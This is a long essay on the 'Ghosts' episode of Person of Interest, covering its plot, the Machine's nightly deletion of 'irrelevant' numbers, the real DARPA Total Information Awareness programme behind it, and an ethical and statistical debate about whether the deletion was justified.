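# "Ghosts" (Person of Interest, 2011): how Finch and Ingram built the Machine and discarded the "irrelevant" numbers

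## What happens in "Ghosts"

Jonathan Nolan's American television drama *Person of Interest* ran on CBS from 2011 to 2016. In the story, the US government secretly acquires an artificial intelligence called the Machine after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It monitors the country's communications and camera feeds to identify people who are about to commit or suffer planned violence. Harold Finch (Michael Emerson), a reclusive software billionaire, built the Machine, and his old friend and business partner Nathan Ingram (Brett Cullen) handed it to the government as his own work. When the series opens in 2011, Ingram is dead and Finch has just hired John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former soldier and CIA officer whom the government believes is dead. They try to rescue people from dangers that the Machine has detected but the authorities never hear about.

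"Ghosts" is the second episode. Greg Plageman and Nolan wrote it, Richard J. Lewis directed it, and CBS first showed it on 29 September 2011, a week after the pilot. Most of the episode follows a case in the present. Short flashbacks to 2002 and 2007 show Finch and Ingram building the Machine and later arguing over the warnings Finch has it discard.

### The flashbacks

A timeline on the Person of Interest Wiki dates the first flashback to 10 June 2002. Ingram finds Finch at work on an empty office floor of IFT, the software company they founded. Finch does not yet have the limp he has in 2011. The Machine is an early version that receives data only from New York, and Finch expects to take another four or five years to finish it.

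Ingram has come from collecting another award, this one for services to humanity. He jokes to Finch that he did not tell the people giving it that "we laid off half the staff in order to build this Orwellian nightmare", a line Doux Reviews quoted at the time. The joke also reflects how the two men have divided the work. Ingram is the company's public face and deals with the officials, who believe that he is building the Machine. According to All The Tropes' *Person of Interest/Recap/S01/E02*, they do not know that Finch exists.

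Finch then shows Ingram what the Machine can do. He points to a monitor on which a swarm of dots covers Manhattan and says, "That's everybody." io9's *Person of Interest makes good on its promises*, written the day after the broadcast, found the moment chilling. Finch is now teaching the Machine to follow individual people, and he and Ingram plan to teach it next to tell criminals from everyone else. Finch also worries that if the public learned of the Machine, the government would have to shut it down.

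By 2007 the Machine works. It has helped the government stop half a dozen major terrorist plots, and only eight people know it exists. Ingram confronts Finch on the same office floor. He has discovered that the Machine also predicts ordinary murders, classifies them as "irrelevant", and erases the list every night. He is horrified that so many people in danger get no help.

Finch defends the rule by answering that they built the Machine to save "everybody", not "somebody". All The Tropes gives this wording, while Person of Interest Wiki's *Harold Finch* has "everyone" and "someone", which mean the same thing. If the first version is right, Finch is repeating a word he used in 2002 for the people the Machine watches. By 2007 he is using it for the people the Machine protects, and as a reason not to help any one of them in particular.

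Ingram's objection has also changed. In 2002 he was uneasy about how much the Machine would see, but in 2007 he accepts this and objects that nobody acts on most of it. The io9 reviewer noticed that privacy plays no part in the second argument, but reversed the two men's positions by attributing the doubts to Finch. Other accounts of the scene agree that Ingram objected and Finch argued against him.

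Viewers who pause the 2007 scene before Finch switches off the monitor can see Jessica Arndt, Reese's former girlfriend, among the faces on the irrelevant list. In the pilot, Finch used her death to recruit Reese, telling him that he had been on the other side of the world when she was killed.

### How the Machine sorts what it finds

Finch explains most of the Machine's workings to Reese in the first episode, and Person of Interest Wiki's *Pilot* gives a transcript of what he says. "Ghosts" adds detail about the data. Taken together, the two episodes describe six steps:

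1. The Machine collects emails, phone calls, bank transactions and camera footage, using powers that the government gave itself after the 2001 attacks.
2. It works out who is who, from the location of mobile phones and by recognising faces.
3. It looks for signs that someone is planning violence. Finch excludes crimes committed in the heat of the moment, but says that people plan many others days or weeks in advance.
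4. It divides what it has found into two lists, relevant and irrelevant.
5. It passes the relevant cases to the National Security Agency or the FBI.
6. At midnight it erases the irrelevant list.

Each person on a list is called a "number" because Finch identifies people by their Social Security numbers. In 2011 he receives only the number, with no indication of what will happen, when, or whether the person is the victim or the perpetrator. In the pilot he and Reese set out to protect a prosecutor, Diane Hansen, and belatedly discover that she is arranging a murder. Finch gets his numbers through a back door, a hidden channel out of the Machine. He tells Reese that he built it himself, though later episodes credit it to Ingram. He limits each message to nine digits because he would lose his access if anyone discovered the back door.

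Finch and Ingram argue about the fourth step, which is different in kind from the first three. By the time the Machine sorts a case, it has already identified a person and detected the danger, and nothing in its predictions marks a murder as unimportant. In the pilot, Finch says he built the Machine to prevent another 9/11, found that "it was seeing all sorts of crimes", and so had to teach it to make two lists. He wrote the rule that separates them to suit his client, so "irrelevant" means irrelevant to the government's purpose. The problem Ingram finds in 2007 is therefore a result of Finch's instructions, which the Machine is following correctly, rather than a bug or a blind spot.

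In the pilot, Finch says that events were relevant if they "would cause massive loss of life". Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine* instead defines irrelevant numbers as those tied to planned violent crimes, including domestic violence, that do not threaten national security. The two definitions usually give the same answer, but a gang could kill a dozen people without threatening the state. The wiki's definition, under which relevant numbers are those tied to national security threats, fits the series as a whole better.

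Finch also tells Reese that someone is murdered in New York every 18 hours, which comes to nearly 490 people a year in one city. Some of those killings are unplanned, and the Machine could not foresee them. Even so, the list Finch erased must have been far longer than the list of half a dozen plots the government stopped, although any one of those plots might have killed many people.

### The Whitaker case

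The present-day story begins with a routine rescue. Reese saves an unfaithful husband from killers his wife hired. Finch then asks Reese to meet him in a cemetery. The next number belongs to Theresa Whitaker, a teenager believed to have been murdered with the rest of her family two years ago. "So we're looking for a ghost?" Reese asks, as quoted in Hollywood.com's *‘Person of Interest’ Recap*.

The official story is that Theresa's father lost his money in the property crash and killed his family on a houseboat. The police never found Theresa's body and assumed that the current had carried it off. In Apple TV's synopsis of *Ghosts* (2011), Reese and Finch start to question whether the Machine is infallible. The Machine turns out to be right, because the official story is wrong and Theresa is alive. She is sleeping rough and skimming data from bank cards to sell online.

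A hired killer had murdered Theresa's parents and brother and made it look as if her father had done it. He let Theresa go because he does not kill children. He is now in prison for another murder, where other inmates despise child killers, and he let slip that she had lived while defending his reputation. The men who had paid him found out. They had wanted land that Theresa's father owned, and she is the legal heir to it. Jimmy Calhoun, the owner of a finance company, and Theresa's uncle, Derek, are behind the plot.

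They send a second killer. While Reese goes after the uncle, Finch hides with Theresa in a hotel room. The killer murders Derek, who refuses to tell him where she is, then finds her by tracing a phone call between her and her aunt. He corners Finch and Theresa at the hotel, where Reese shoots him. Reese sends the police detective Joss Carter (Taraji P. Henson) to collect Theresa. Theresa's testimony leads to Calhoun's arrest, and she goes home with her aunt.

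The case matters to the flashbacks mainly because of its dates. Several people planned and paid for the Whitaker murders, the kind of crime the Machine was built to predict. The murders took place around 2009, when Finch's rule was in force. If the Machine worked as Finch describes, it had at least one number connected with the family and erased it at midnight. Doux Reviews suggested at the time that the Machine may have ignored the killings, and that this prompts Finch's memories. "Ignored" is probably the wrong word, because the Machine would have detected the threat before discarding the number under Finch's rule. Theresa survived only because the man sent to kill her had a personal rule against it.

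The hotel scenes also show how Finch has changed since 2007, when he would not let the Machine save "somebody". In 2011 he risks his life for one girl, despite an injury that keeps him from running. Mark Oshiro, in *Mark Watches 'Person of Interest'*, took the title to refer partly to Finch's conscience, and described the midnight deletion as Finch's way of wiping it clean every night. Ross Bonaime, in Paste's *Person of Interest*, suggested that Finch and Reese may eventually be found, as Theresa was after hiding from the world.

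Finch has spent 17 years in a junior software job at a company he secretly owns, reasoning that nobody would look for the owner in a cubicle. Reese tracks him down there, but when he returns at the end of the episode, the desk is empty. Finch limps out with a box of his belongings, drops it in the rubbish and passes a bronze-style memorial in the lobby.

 It is a bust of Ingram, with the dates 1962–2010, as a recap on the discussion site MetaFilter, *Person of Interest* (2024), records.

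Until that shot, viewers could have assumed that Ingram had left the company. ShowbizMonkeys' *Person of Interest* drew the obvious inference that his death drove Finch to stop ignoring the numbers. That fits what Finch told Reese in the pilot, that he realised his mistake only later and that the irrelevant list "was eating away at me". But "Ghosts" doesn't explain how Ingram's death led to Finch's change of mind, and only later episodes revealed how Ingram died.

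### Reception

About 12.51 million people in the United States watched "Ghosts", some 6 per cent fewer than the 13.33 million who watched the pilot, but the first season averaged 14.34 million viewers.

Reviews were mostly favourable, with reservations about the weekly case. Zack Handlen gave the episode a B− in The A.V. Club. He called the Whitaker plot a "land-deal-gone-bad kind of story" that a dozen other crime series could have told about as well. He also found the premise oddly old-fashioned because it assumed that giving a computer and a government access to every call and email was a good thing. Bonaime gave it 6 out of 10 in Paste. He thought all the interesting material was in the flashbacks, but the series focused on the present, which he found boring. The Hollywood.com recap also asked for more about Finch, the Machine and the government, and less hand-to-hand combat. Doux Reviews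 was happier with the balance and thought it bold to include so much of Finch's past in only the second episode.

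## The real surveillance programmes behind the Machine

### Where the creators got the idea

Most of the premise of "Ghosts" is already present in Jonathan Nolan's memories of his childhood in 1970s Britain, when the authorities were putting up security cameras because of IRA bombings. In World Screen's *Exclusive Interview*, he said he understood even then that there were more cameras than people to watch them, and wondered what they might record without anyone noticing. He added that if anybody was watching, they were looking for terrorism, not kidnappings or gang warfare.

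After 2001, Nolan noticed cameras spreading in the United States too. He said in TIME's *The Real Government Data-Mining Program Behind the Machine on Person of Interest* that only automation could cope with so much footage, and that idea led him to the Machine.

The series also grew out of *The Dark Knight*, the 2008 Batman film that Nolan wrote with his brother Christopher. Batman turns the city's mobile phones into a surveillance system to find the Joker, and his ally Lucius Fox, who thinks this is too much power, destroys it afterwards. Nolan developed the idea for the series while writing the film, according to Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan's 'Person of Interest' predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025). He had realised that processing so much data would take neural networks, software that learns from examples, and had noticed that Batman is too busy with supervillains to deal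 with much ordinary crime. For television he split Batman into two men, the rich recluse Finch and the vigilante Reese.

Nolan used *The Watchers*, journalist Shane Harris's book on American surveillance, for technical background and talked to former NSA, CIA and technology workers. Harris also visited the show to brief its makers. In an October 2013 Smithsonian magazine interview, *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*, Nolan said that much of the Machine's mechanism came from Admiral John Poindexter and his Total Information Awareness programme (TIA).

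### Total Information Awareness

Poindexter had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser and a central figure in the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. A court convicted him of several felonies in 1990, but an appeals court overturned the convictions a year later. By 2001 he was working for a defence contractor on ways to predict terrorist attacks from scattered data. According to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006), he proposed "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism" to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, five weeks after 9/11. In January 2002 DARPA opened an Information Awareness Office and put him in charge.

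TIA was the office's attempt to join its separate research projects into one prototype. DARPA had $10 million for this work in 2003, out of $137.5 million for everything the office managed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*.

Poindexter explained the reasoning in an August 2002 speech, *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*. Terrorists must make transactions to prepare an attack, and these leave traces among those of billions of innocent transactions. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) gives examples of the records DARPA had in mind: applications for passports, visas and driving licences, car rentals, and purchases of airline tickets and chemicals. DARPA wanted to connect these with events such as arrests. Private companies held most of the databases, so the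 government would have needed access to them.

DARPA described the procedure in its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003). A team of experts would imagine possible attacks and work out what the attackers would have to buy, book or learn beforehand. Analysts would then search the databases for those combinations, develop competing explanations of what they found, and pass them to officials who would weigh how to respond. The same office also had projects to recognise people at a distance by their faces and movements, and to pick out suspicious behaviour on video.

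Most of what the Machine takes in therefore appears somewhere in DARPA's plans. The timetables also fit, though this may be a coincidence. DARPA gave 2007 as TIA's completion date, and in the flashback to June 2002 Finch expects to need another four or five years.

Unlike the Machine, TIA kept people involved at every stage, and it had a much narrower target. Its analysts would have searched for patterns that experts had linked to terrorism, and a man planning to murder his wife might not match any of them. TIA would mostly have missed such "irrelevant" murders, so it would have had no list of them to delete. Finch has this problem only because Nolan gave the Machine the ability to recognise violent intentions in general.

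TIA also fell far short of the Machine's abilities. By August 2003 its experimental network had 320 users, and Pentagon investigators had used its software to find connections in interrogation reports from Guantánamo Bay. But in May 2003 DARPA told Congress that it had only just begun testing, on artificial data, whether software could find terrorist patterns in masses of transactions, and that it had no results. Government Executive reported that some of the tools crashed when NSA researchers tried them on the NSA's own data.

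DARPA said that its tests used only artificial data and lawfully obtained foreign intelligence. But two months earlier, the Congressional Research Service had reported that an Army test site was using data about "U.S. persons" that intelligence agencies could already hold legally.

### The planned privacy protections

Poindexter expected trouble over privacy and funded research into it. In American RadioWorks' *John Poindexter*, he described a "privacy appliance", a device that would sit between the analyst and a database and check each query. It would have relied on selective revelation, in which an analyst would first get a general answer that identified no one and would need further permission to see more. A permanent audit trail would record who had searched for what.

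These were research aims, and DARPA had no finished product. In 2003, its dedicated privacy project had a budget of about $3.9 million, less than 3 per cent of the cost of the office's programmes.

### Why Congress stopped it, and what survived

TIA was never secret, but few people outside the field had heard of it until November 2002, when the columnist William Safire warned in the New York Times that it was not "some far-out Orwellian scenario" but a real threat to personal freedom. Critics feared that the government would gain access to vast amounts of information about ordinary Americans and mistake some of them for terrorists. Poindexter's past added to their distrust. Early in 2003 Congress threatened to cut off the programme's funding unless it received a detailed report, and DARPA renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. In July the New York Times revealed that Poindexter's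 office was studying a futures market in which analysts could bet on likely attacks. The Pentagon forced him out within two weeks.

In September 2003 Congress cut off TIA's funding and ordered the office to close immediately. Senator Ron Wyden (2003), who had led the opposition, said that the government could fight terrorism "without cannibalizing civil liberties" and that TIA had failed that test.

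The same law exempted from the ban "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign counterterrorism intelligence (section 8131, *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, Congressional Record, 2003). Congress funded these tools through a classified annex. Agencies could use them only in military operations abroad, or in intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

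A research unit at NSA headquarters, the Advanced Research and Development Activity, took over the experimental network later that year. Some projects continued under new names, including "Basketball" and "Topsail" (Salon, 2006, summarising reporting in National Journal). The unit dropped the privacy research and the audit trails.

The National Research Council concluded that Congress had driven the work out of public view and ended the research that might have made it safer. The council's account of the transfer relies largely on National Journal, so it does not independently confirm the magazine's reporting, but the exception is written into the law.

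### Nolan's version on the radio

Nolan described the history of TIA in NPR's *Abrams And Nolan Nab A 'Person Of Interest'* in November 2011, about six weeks after CBS showed "Ghosts". He said that Poindexter was heading DARPA in 2003 and 2004, that Congress found out about the programme and shut it down, and that Poindexter then moved it into the NSA.

Nolan's outline is right. Congress did close the programme at DARPA, and much of the work did go to the NSA's research unit. But most of the details are wrong. Poindexter ran one of DARPA's eight technical offices, from January 2002 to August 2003, while Tony Tether ran the agency. Poindexter had described TIA in a public speech, so Congress did not uncover a secret. He had already left the government when Congress voted, so he could not have moved the work. But while still in office he had persuaded the NSA to join the test network, which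 may be where Nolan's version comes from.

Congress publicly banned the programme but funded part of it through a classified budget. Nolan's mistaken account of the transfer, in which an official got round Congress, changes the moral of the story.

### The black box and the Gmail comparison

Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that the writers had asked themselves how anyone could build such a system conscientiously. Officials who could search everybody's communications could use them to destroy political rivals or sort citizens by their opinions. The simplest solution seemed to be a black box, which takes in all the information and gives out only the answer. Nolan said Gmail works exactly this way. When pitching the series, he pointed out that people were shocked at first to see advertisements related to their emails, but soon stopped minding because only software was reading them.

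A black box addresses the abuse that worried Nolan. Officials who cannot search the data cannot look up a senator's phone calls, and the Machine chooses whose number they receive. This protection lasts only as long as officials have no access to the data. Nolan also worried about storage, and asked what a future president might do with emails kept from 2013.

In other respects Gmail is a poor comparison. When its software misreads an email, the user sees a silly advertisement, but when the Machine makes a mistake, armed agents with no evidence to check first may go after an innocent person. Gmail's users also know that the service exists and can close their accounts, whereas the people the Machine watches have never heard of it.

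The black box also hides the rule that separates relevant numbers from irrelevant ones. The government receives only the relevant numbers, and even Ingram did not discover until 2007 that the others were deleted every night. No judge, legislator or voter could object to a rule they had no way of knowing about. The design keeps officials from misusing the data, but it puts no limit on Finch, who wrote the rule alone.

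TIA's planned protections were almost the reverse of the Machine's. Under selective revelation, an analyst would have seen the suspicious pattern first and needed permission to learn whose it was. The Machine gives officials the identity but withholds the pattern, which prevents them from browsing but also leaves them no way to judge whether the answer is right. TIA's version would have allowed for checking, but it would have required trusting the people who granted the permissions. Given what happened to the audit trails, Nolan had some reason not to trust them.

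Nolan recalled in Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show To Include A.I.* that early in development someone asked whether the show needed to explain where the numbers came from, or mention a machine at all. A subheading in the article blames the network, but Nolan said only "someone". In Nolan's account, Plageman insisted that viewers had to understand that "this is about A.I." If Plageman had lost the argument, Finch and Ingram would have had no machine to build in "Ghosts".

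When the series began, the producers publicly avoided describing the Machine as anything more than a futuristic version of existing surveillance, according to Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*.

### After Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that showed how much data the agency was collecting. The documents revealed PRISM, a programme that gathered communications from internet companies. *Person of Interest* had just finished its second season, and journalists who had treated its premise as science fiction now asked its creators how they had known. Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that he had reacted with "a mixture of jubilation and horror". Some commentators read the series as a defence of PRISM, an interpretation he called ridiculous.

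He was surprised by how little people minded. In an interview reposted as TVWriter's *PERSON OF INTEREST Exec Prods Talk About The Machine*, he cited a poll in which more than half of Americans were not much bothered by PRISM. The writers had always assumed that there would be a massive outcry if the public discovered the Machine, and he joked that this might be the only science fiction in the show. Finch makes the same assumption in "Ghosts", when he worries that exposure would force the government to shut the Machine down. His assumption was reasonable in 2002, and the fate of TIA a year later supports it, at least for the public part of the programme. The response to Snowden suggests that it might have been wrong by 2013.

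By 2025 the show was known more for its treatment of artificial intelligence than of surveillance. Nolan told Semafor that people talked to him about *Person of Interest* more than almost anything else he had made. He said he had no "particular gift for prophecy", because the pieces had been there for anyone who cared to look.

### The Machine and government surveillance in 2026

The NSA of Snowden's time collected far more than it could analyse, much like the problem Nolan noticed as a boy, of more cameras than people to watch them. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalled that when the agency had to justify its mass collection to Congress, all it could show was one $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. Ball, who worked on the Snowden stories for the Guardian, argued that AI has now removed this limit on analysis, because existing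 language models could combine information from many sources and analyse it as it arrives.

Finch builds a single secret system for the government, whereas in 2026 American agencies buy much of their data and software from private companies. The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) describes local police tracking number plates with cameras from the company Flock, and the immigration agency ICE using Palantir's software to track and round up immigrants. Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media argued there that contractors let the government avoid getting warrants it would otherwise need. Nolan and Plageman had seen some of this coming, and in 2014 they talked to Gizmodo about private firms taking over the work of the CIA and NSA.

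The biggest difference is that officials can choose whom to look for with these systems, so they aren't black boxes in Nolan's sense. Ball described a hypothetical scenario in which federal agents use purchased data to identify protesters before they reach the street, and argued that all the technology for it already exists. Finch designed the Machine to prevent this kind of political use.

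## Should the irrelevant numbers have been deleted?

### Finch's case

Finch defends the nightly deletion in one line of "Ghosts", but his full argument is longer. By 2007 the Machine has stopped half a dozen major terrorist plots, and Finch believes it can keep doing so only in secret. Acting on an irrelevant number always carries some risk of exposure. A rescue saves one person, while exposure could get the Machine shut down and leave everyone unprotected, so Finch chooses not to attempt the rescue. The fan-written site TV Tropes lists this under "The Needs of the Many" and quotes a blunter version, in which Finch says that people have been dying for a long time and "We can't save all of them."

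He is right about that, but the death tolls support him less than the contrast between "somebody" and "everybody" suggests. The attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people. New York had 496 murders in 2007, according to the NYPD's *Seven Major Felony Offenses* (2026). At that rate, ordinary murders in that city alone would kill about as many people every six years.

Suppose the Machine prevents one attack on the scale of 9/11 every six years, saving about 500 lives a year. Suppose also that killers plan half of New York's murders in advance, and that acting on the list would prevent them all, saving another 250. The Machine would then save 750 lives a year instead of 500, so acting on the list would be a mistake only if it cut the Machine's working life by more than a third. These figures are guesses, and counting murders in other cities would raise the threshold. Even so, to justify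 deleting the list, Finch has to show that the risk of exposure is large, not merely that it exists.

Another argument for deletion, separate from exposure, is that a list of people who may be about to kill someone is dangerous to keep. Many of them have done nothing yet, and an official could use the list to blackmail or harass them. An essay in the online magazine Law & Liberty similarly admires Finch's design because the government can't aim the Machine at people of its own choosing, and cites his later description of it as a shield and not a sword. Erasing the names fits that design. But this is only a reason not to keep them for long. Finch could have sent out warnings during the day and still erased the list at midnight.

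### Ingram's case

Ingram thinks knowledge brings responsibility. Someone who learns of a coming murder and could warn the victim, but deletes the information instead, shares responsibility for the death, though the killer is more to blame. According to MetaFilter's recap, Ingram also says in "No Good Deed", a later episode of the first season, that everyone is relevant to someone.

Finch makes much the same argument when he recruits Reese in the pilot, according to the transcript on Person of Interest Wiki. Reese wakes in a hotel room and hears a woman screaming next door. He breaks in and finds only Finch. The screams are a recording from 12 August 2008, when a husband murdered his wife in that room for the insurance money. Finch tells Reese that he couldn't have saved her, but could have if he had known in time.

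Finch leaves out that the Machine had probably detected the danger and erased the number, since a murder for insurance money is usually planned and his rule was in force in August 2008. To persuade Reese that nobody should ignore such warnings, he is using a death that his own rule may have allowed.

Ingram's position also has a problem, because it has no obvious stopping point. If detecting a danger creates a duty to act, then the more dangers the Machine can detect, the more duties there are. Acting on them all would soon mean sending people into marriages, debts and family quarrels all over the country. Ingram was once uneasy about how much the Machine would see, yet he would be giving it a larger part in ordinary people's lives.

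### The scholars' case

Finch and Ingram disagree about what to do with the Machine's results, but both accept that it should watch everyone in secret and that its results are correct. Academic critics of the series have challenged these assumptions.

Grondin and Hogue argue in *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance* (2023) that the series adds to the hype about big data as a cure for everything and makes surveillance seem banal. They think it could have supported a thorough analysis of the politics of algorithmic surveillance, but doesn't because it is uncritical of AI's role in detecting security risks. "Ghosts" is a good example, because the Machine is right even about a girl the police believed dead.

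Grondin had been more hopeful nine years earlier. In *Publicizing the US National Security State through Entertainment* (2014), he wrote that the series had almost anticipated PRISM and that its dystopia could be a basis for criticising the state's violations of privacy.

*The Discourse of Fear in American TV Fiction* (Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez, 2016) studies the first four seasons, drawing on the sociologist Frank Furedi, who argues that Western societies now prepare for what is possible rather than what is likely. The paper argues that the series reinforces this fear of possible dangers by presenting ordinary people as helpless and danger as inevitable. In its reading, only the heroes can do anything, and they never consider political action. "Ghosts" supports that last point, since Ingram complains only to Finch.

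Some of their evidence is less convincing. They list "Orwellian nightmare" among the phrases that present citizens as subject to powers they cannot control, but in "Ghosts" it is a joke between the two men building the Machine. Inevitability is also an odd charge against the pilot, in which Reese says that nobody can stop bad things from happening and Finch replies, "What if you could?"

*Terror TV and Person of Interest*, a curator's note on the scholarly site MediaCommons, describes the series as "fetishizing" the data mining that lets its heroes rescue people, though the note's author had earlier found the show's picture of inescapable surveillance far from cheerful. Both reactions make sense. Viewers who want Theresa to live have to be glad the Machine was watching her.

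This suggests that Finch and Ingram started their argument too late, though it doesn't settle what Finch should do with the list at midnight. They could have asked what entitled two software engineers to sort the population at all before asking whether to rescue the irrelevant. Finch's test for relevance in the pilot is "massive loss of life", so 496 New Yorkers who die one at a time are irrelevant, even though the same deaths in a single explosion would be a national emergency.

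The sorting may not even separate terrorism from ordinary crime reliably. Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez describe a second-season episode about Fermín Ordóñez, a Cuban-born taxi driver who seems to be in danger from ordinary street crime but turns out to be involved with an Estonian gang that trades in information about international terrorism. A rule that erases ordinary-looking cases every night could destroy the first clue to an attack, which is what Finch built the Machine to find.

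### Were there too many names?

In New York, at least, there were not. The city's 496 murders in 2007 come to about 1.4 a day, or one every 17.7 hours, close to the 18 hours Finch mentions to Reese. By 2025 the number had fallen to 309.

The murder count is only a rough guide to the length of the list. It includes unplanned killings, which the Machine couldn't foresee, and leaves out kidnappings and failed attempts to kill. The NYPD records attempted murders as felony assaults, of which there were 17,493 in 2007, about 48 a day. Many of those were presumably unplanned fights. A perfectly accurate list for the city would therefore have had between one and 50 cases a day, probably towards the lower end.

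The police already handled more than that. New York City's *2007 Annual Fact Sheet* on domestic violence records 76,602 home visits by the NYPD's domestic violence unit that year, about 210 a day and nearly twice as many as in 2002. Preventing a murder takes longer than a home visit. But if each threatened murder took four detectives a week, the city would have had about ten cases open at once and needed about 40 detectives. At 50 cases a day, it would have needed 1,400, a serious burden, but 50 is almost certainly far too high.

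Finding the likely killer would often have been fairly easy. The Death Penalty Information Center (2007) reported that the police had logged 428 killings by 18 November 2007, and that strangers had committed only 35 of them. Most were committed by friends or acquaintances of the victims or were connected with drugs or gangs. A detective with the right name would usually have known where to start. So workload does not justify the deletion, and Finch has to defend it on grounds of secrecy.

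### Would acting on the list have exposed the Machine?

Anonymous tips would be a poor way to use the list without revealing its source, given the form in which Finch receives the numbers in 2011. The police could not tell from a Social Security number whether to protect someone or arrest them, and they would have no evidence for doing either.

The case of Diane Hansen, the prosecutor in the pilot, shows how a tip could go wrong. She is working with corrupt police officers, and they plan to kill her colleague Wheeler. A call to the police might have reached the conspirators. Calling Hansen instead would have told her that someone suspected her, and Wheeler would have heard nothing because his number never came up. Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez count 16 victims and seven aggressors among the people behind the first season's numbers, so warning everyone on the list would have alerted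 an aggressor nearly a third of the time.

In 2007 Finch was better placed. He had the irrelevant list on a monitor in his own office, and the Machine had the emails and calls it had used to identify the danger. He could have sent the police something much more useful than a Social Security number. More detail would have made them more likely to act, but also more likely to look for him, because they would have wondered how he knew what people had said in private calls.

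His record would also have made detectives suspicious. They might have attributed one correct tip to an informer, but they would have started to question a source that predicted several murders a week and was never wrong. Sharing the list officially would have been no safer, because only eight people knew of the Machine in 2007, and passing cases to police departments would have meant either telling many more people or inventing a cover story every time.

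Finch's worry is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't support the rule he chose. The risk grows with the number of warnings, so he had reason to send few and to vary how he sent them. He sent none, though one careful tip a month would have saved some lives at little risk.

Later events in the series are a poor test of his fears. Carter is already tracking the man in the suit in "Ghosts", and Mark Oshiro noticed that she is the only officer convinced one man is behind all the incidents. By the second season, Finch says in the opening narration that the authorities are hunting him and Reese. But Reese's methods, such as stopping a car with a grenade launcher in the pilot, tend to attract more attention than an anonymous phone call would.

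The muted response to Snowden suggests that exposing the Machine might not have led to its shutdown anyway. Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that another NSA whistleblower, William Binney, had already been describing the agency's surveillance in public for years. In the pilot, Finch says the public wanted protection but didn't want to know how it worked. If he is right, people might have kept the Machine even if they were angry to learn about it.

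### Is deleting a warning worse than never having one?

A victim whose number the Machine produced and then deleted is no worse off than one it never detected, and nobody would have blamed Finch for building a machine that could recognise only terrorists.

But Finch did build a machine that could recognise murderers, and this changes what people can fairly expect of him. If a hospital X-rays a patient for a broken rib and the picture shows a tumour, the doctors can't throw the picture away just because they were only looking for fractures. The irrelevant numbers could have been used to help people, and Finch had them deleted.

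Finch can't rely much on never having known about any particular murder. The Machine made the list and erased it, normally without anyone reading it, but Finch knew what kind of people were on it and had written the rule that kept him from learning their names. He could also have changed that rule on any day before midnight, so each night's deletion was in effect a new decision.

TV Tropes compares the design with Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people or allow them to come to harm through inaction. The Machine breaks the second part of this law, but the site notes that the Machine had no autonomy at this stage, so Finch is responsible.

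The main wrong was failing to warn people. If Finch had kept every name in a locked file and ignored it, the victims would have been no better off. Deleting the names also did some damage by destroying evidence that might help after a crime. The police blamed Theresa Whitaker's father for killing his family, and a surviving record could have led them to the right man two years earlier. But Finch could fairly reply that leaving a permanent archive of everyone's suspected intentions in a government building would have been worse.

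### Who decided that these people were irrelevant?

Accounts of the series differ on whether the government or Finch was responsible for disregarding the "irrelevant" numbers. In the second-season narration, which Grondin quotes, Finch says the government considers these people "irrelevant" and adds, "We don't." A plot summary on IMDb also attributes the category to the government. But in the pilot, Finch says he had to teach the Machine to make two lists. All The Tropes calls the deletion his decision, and MetaFilter's recap of "Ghosts" describes Ingram as shocked that Finch is teaching the Machine to ignore these people.

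The accounts are easier to reconcile if the Machine's purpose, the sorting and the deletion are considered separately. The government set the purpose by asking for a system to find terrorists. Finch wrote the rule that sorted the cases. The contract may have required such a rule, because the government had not asked for murders, but nothing in Finch's account suggests that it required him to delete the irrelevant numbers. Officials never saw a list of ordinary victims that they could have rejected.

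Finch's narration is a little unfair to the government, and he has the most to gain from that unfairness. When he says "We don't" consider these people irrelevant, this is true of him in 2012, but it wasn't in 2007, when Ingram objected and Finch switched off the monitor.

### What if the Machine made mistakes?

Finch tells Reese in the pilot that his information is "incomplete, but it's never wrong". The whole argument over deleting the irrelevant numbers depends on that accuracy, which no real system could come close to matching.

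New York had about 8.2 million people in 2007. If a system checked all of them every day, caught every coming murder, and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the people who had nothing to do with one, it would produce about 8,200 false alarms a day and one or two real ones. Only about one alarm in 6,000 would identify someone planning a murder or in danger of one. To follow up every alarm, the police would need to make nearly 40 times as many visits as the domestic violence unit made in 2007.

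So few people are involved in a murder on any given day that even a tiny error rate among everyone else would produce far more false alarms than correct ones. For even half of its alarms to be right, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one person in six million each day.

With a system like that, Finch would be erasing thousands of names, nearly all of them of harmless people, and Ingram could no longer accuse him of erasing knowledge of a coming murder. Deleting the names every night would be a sensible way to protect the people on the list. Anonymous tips would be worse than useless, because the police would soon learn to ignore them.

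Innocent people would make up an even larger share of the relevant list, since terrorist plots are much rarer than murders. If half a dozen plots over several years involved ten people each, the Machine would have had 60 terrorists to find, while an error rate of 0.1 per cent would add more than 8,000 innocent people a day in New York alone. Grondin and Hogue's complaint about the show's uncritical picture of AI is strongest here. Finch and Ingram can argue about whom to save only because Nolan gave them a machine that reliably identifies who is in danger.

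## What later episodes add about the deletion

### The one-dollar sale and the back door

"Super", which CBS first showed on 12 January 2012, returns to the building of the Machine. All The Tropes' *Person of Interest/Recap/S01/E11* dates the episode's flashbacks to 2005, two years before the argument in "Ghosts". Alicia Corwin, the government's liaison with Ingram, wants results, and Ingram gives her a piece of paper with nine digits. She comes back with Denton Weeks, the deputy director of the NSA. The digits are the Social Security number of Gordon Kurzweil, who turned out to be a traitor, and Weeks wants to know how a computer program found him when federal agents couldn't.

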